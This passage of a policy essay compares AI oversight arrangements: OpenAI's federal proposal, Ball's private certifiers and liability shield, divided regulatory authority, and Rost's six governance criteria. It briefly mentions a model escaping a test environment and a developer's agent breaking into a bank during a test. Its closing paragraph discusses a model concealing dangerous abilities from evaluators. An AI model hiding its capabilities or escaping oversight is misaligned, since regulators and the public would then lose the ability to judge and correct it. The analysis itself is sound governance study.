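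OpenAI has asked for stricter rules in some respects. In an October letter to California's governor, it backed requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its federal proposal would require a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

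These limits fit badly with the proposal's premise that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules. OpenAI could answer that Congress would use CAISI's findings to make stricter rules later. That plan is reasonable for risks that grow slowly, but much weaker if the first model to fail an evaluation is also the first that could cause a catastrophe, because its developer would still decide whether to release it.

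The proposal would also override state laws on the same risks, so California could no longer enforce a stricter rule than the one Congress chose. Congress may take up the question soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both houses in November, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. They expect the states may still move faster than Congress.

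Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would make bad auditors easier to identify but would not oblige developers to hire good ones. SB 813, as first proposed, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have strengthened a developer's defence against claims for injury or property damage.

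### Private certifiers

Under Ball's fuller version of the idea behind SB 813, developers would accept private oversight in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A legislature would create a commission, with members from government agencies and others appointed by elected officials. The commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety standards and annually audit the developers that chose it. A developer would lose its protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body that certified it withdrew the certificate.

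The legislature's role gives the scheme some legal authority, but Ball wants to deny the commission broad power to make rules, so that politicians cannot interfere and certifiers can experiment. Private certifiers, rather than anyone who represents the public, would therefore set the acceptable level of risk. Two developers with equally dangerous models could also face different standards because they chose different certifiers.

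Letting firms choose their own regulator has gone badly before. In March 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and came under a new federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The agency earned fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency.

Ball expects this problem and proposes a strong deterrent. If a certifier negligently ignores one developer's failures, the commission can cancel its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection. Careful developers would have a reason to avoid lenient certifiers. But the penalty is so broad that the commission might hesitate to use it, especially if one certifier covered most of the industry. It would also harm developers that had done nothing wrong. This need not be unjust, because they would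 lose a legal privilege and not a right, but they should at least have time to find another certifier.

An annual audit may also be too slow for models that change every week. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a useful method for medical devices that also change often. As Rost describes it, the manufacturer and the agency agree in advance which changes are acceptable, and any other change requires a new review. A certifier could do the same, for example by allowing routine updates but requiring new tests when a model gains the ability to operate other people's computers.

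### The victim's remedy

Suppose a thief uses a certified model to empty a teacher's bank account, after the developer carelessly failed to fix a known way around its safeguards. The teacher can sue the thief, but she can recover her money only if he is found and still has it. She can sue the developer only if it was grossly negligent. If the developer's own agent had broken into the bank during a test, she could still sue the developer, because Ball would keep developers liable for their own use of their models. Hugging Face would therefore have kept its claim against OpenAI.

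Ball defends the protection by comparing developers with telephone and electricity companies. Nobody can sue a telephone company for a fraud committed over its lines. He argues that intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so a developer could foresee almost any harm, and courts might hold it responsible for nearly everything people do. He also worries that juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, and that victims would sue the richest company instead of the one most at fault.

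The comparison between AI developers and telephone companies is only partly convincing. A telephone company cannot easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, whereas developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how customers use them. It is reasonable to require more care from a party with that much control. Courts can also limit liability to harms that the developer should have prevented, without making it pay for everything its customers do.

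On Kant's account, a legislature may decide who bears a loss, so the teacher's lack of consent is not enough to make removing her claim a wrong. She can still claim against the thief, just as the original owner of the stolen horse in Kant's example can still claim against someone else. But if thieves usually disappear, her remaining claim is nearly worthless, and the law would be protecting a careless developer by leaving the loss with the person the developer endangered. A legislature would have trouble explaining why she should bear it.

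One American model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited nuclear power companies' liability for accidents. The US Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It reasoned that victims received a fair substitute, because the Act guaranteed a large sum in compensation and did not require them to prove fault. Ball's scheme gives the teacher no such substitute.

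Ball's own figures support replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund much better than they support simply abolishing the lawsuits. He reports that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under a federal programme for people injured by vaccines. If lawsuits over misuse cost developers $40 million a year, victims would receive about $20 million. If developers instead paid $30 million a year into a fund as efficient as the vaccine programme, victims would receive about $25.5 million and developers would save $10 million.

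Ball also considers weaker forms of protection. The immunity could cover only smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, or certification could create a presumption that the developer had been careful. The presumption is preferable on a rights-based view because a victim could still win by proving carelessness. Ball accepts that some developers might then decline to join. But OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability, so full immunity may not be needed to gain the industry's cooperation, particularly if the law makes oversight compulsory.

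### Dividing authority among several bodies

To avoid relying on any single overseer, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, draw on the separation of powers and federalism to propose several centres of authority that check one another. They argue that current law treats AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, each with its own rules, so nobody oversees AI's power as a whole. They cite an MIT mapping project which found that most AI rules apply only after developers have made the main design choices.

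One proposal treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, without claiming that they are persons. This still risks obscuring responsibility, because a developer might blame the AI "actor" for harm that the developer's own decisions caused. Institutions can divide authority over developers without adding another party between a company and its victims.

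An agency that approved a developer's test environment would have a reason to play down its own mistake if it also investigated a model's escape from that environment. American aviation avoids this conflict by having the National Transportation Safety Board investigate crashes while a different agency certifies aircraft. An AI law could similarly assign setting limits, inspecting companies, investigating accidents and deciding appeals to different bodies.

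Dividing oversight among several bodies also has drawbacks. A safety inspector might order a developer to keep its users' conversations as evidence while a privacy regulator orders it to delete them. Each body might also assume that another was watching a particular risk. Kant argued for the state on the ground that people need a common authority to settle what the law requires, and his argument applies here. Several bodies can share the work if a statute assigns each task and a court can resolve conflicts between them.

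Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, also proposes giving the public a direct role, through a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would serve for two years after three months of training. Developers, researchers and members of the public would submit sets of principles for AI models, CAISI would vet them, and the council would choose three. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. Council members would not depend on a company for their places, as participants in a company's own consultation do. But voters could not remove them, and developers could refuse the contracts, so the council is better suited to decisions about what the government buys than to decisions about risks to everyone.

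### The verdicts together

How well dividing authority works depends on the powers each body has, so it has no single score. The other arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Legal authorisation | Reciprocity | Independent adjudication | Enforceability | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
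| White House accord | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| State laws such as SB 53 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| EU rules on frontier models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ball's private certifiers | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The EU does better than California on authorisation because the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, whatever limit the developer has set for itself. The EU passes on adjudication because the Court of Justice can cancel the Commission's fines. State laws keep developers' incident reports confidential but still pass on publicity, because the statutes openly provide for that confidentiality. Ball's scheme fails on reciprocity because developers choose their regulator and can leave, while someone injured by a developer's customer has no choice about losing her claim.

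The EU's perfect score is misleading in one respect, because the tests require someone independent to decide disputes but do not specify who may bring them. The nurse whom a biased model ranked too low still has no claim against the model's developer.

### Rost's six criteria

Rost's list makes up for part of this. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes six criteria from political theory and research on AI safety:

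- **Legitimacy:** the people whom decisions bind could accept the reasons for them.
- **Accountability:** a body must explain itself to an independent forum that can impose consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** outsiders can correct or stop the system.
- **Non-domination:** affected people can effectively challenge decisions.
- **Subsidiarity:** authority stays at the lowest level that can use it well.
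- **Resilience:** the arrangement keeps working when part of it fails.

Rost's criteria of accountability and corrigibility overlap with the tests of adjudication and enforceability. The legitimacy criterion partly overlaps with the tests of authorisation and publicity, but also requires the reasons to be good enough. The reciprocity test has no direct equivalent among Rost's criteria, and none of the five tests covers the criteria of subsidiarity or resilience.

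Rost rated six existing arrangements on each criterion as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Developers' voluntary commitments did worst, failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience. Self-regulation therefore ranks last on both lists. But Rost gave the EU's AI Act the same six ratings as the software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. He rated both strained on legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, and adequate on the other three.

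The five tests distinguish between these two cases. The EU publishes its rules, but the company behind the best-known sentencing software keeps its method secret, so a defendant cannot see how it produced her score. Rost marks the EU down partly because only three of its 27 countries had named both of the required national authorities by early 2025. That is a good reason to doubt the rules on high-risk uses, but it matters less for frontier developers because the Commission enforces the rules on their models.

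The lists also give different results for nuclear inspections. Rost rates the International Atomic Energy Agency above the EU on legitimacy, accountability and subsidiarity, and below it only on corrigibility. The five tests would put the EU first, because the nuclear treaty lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. Rost counts this privilege under non-domination, but he rates the EU equally low there because outside groups cannot get the data they need to audit high-risk systems.

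The five tests and Rost's criteria would again give different results for OpenAI's plan to replace state safety laws with a single federal one. A national law could pass all five tests as easily as 50 state laws could. Rost's criteria would require a good reason for taking the decision away from the states. They would also rate the national law as less resilient, because no state could step in if the federal agency lost its funding or its independence. Including resilience is an advantage of his list. The FDA, for example, has strong legal powers but has lost about 15% of its staff, which the five tests would not measure.

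Under Rost's framework in its original form, failing any one criterion is enough to reject a proposal. The UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models, would fail on corrigibility because it cannot compel a developer to do anything. The five tests are more lenient towards a single body, so the institute and a regulator could pass together if Parliament gave the regulator power to act on the institute's findings. No such law existed in early 2026, so the British arrangement was inadequate under both Rost's criteria and the five tests.

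Rost made these ratings alone, using a framework he designed, and he asks other researchers to repeat them. He cannot tell whether voluntary commitments fail because the models are so capable or because companies designed the commitments to be weak. Weak design could explain most of the result, since a voluntary promise to limit pollution would fail several of the same criteria.

His more troubling claim is that every form of oversight assumes that the overseers can evaluate what they oversee. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but a test that fails to find a dangerous ability does not prove that a model lacks it. A regulator could pass all five tests and still approve a model that had concealed its abilities. Legislators can reduce this problem by relying more on rules that inspectors can check without understanding the model, such as a requirement that its computers be physically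 disconnected from the internet during a hacking test.
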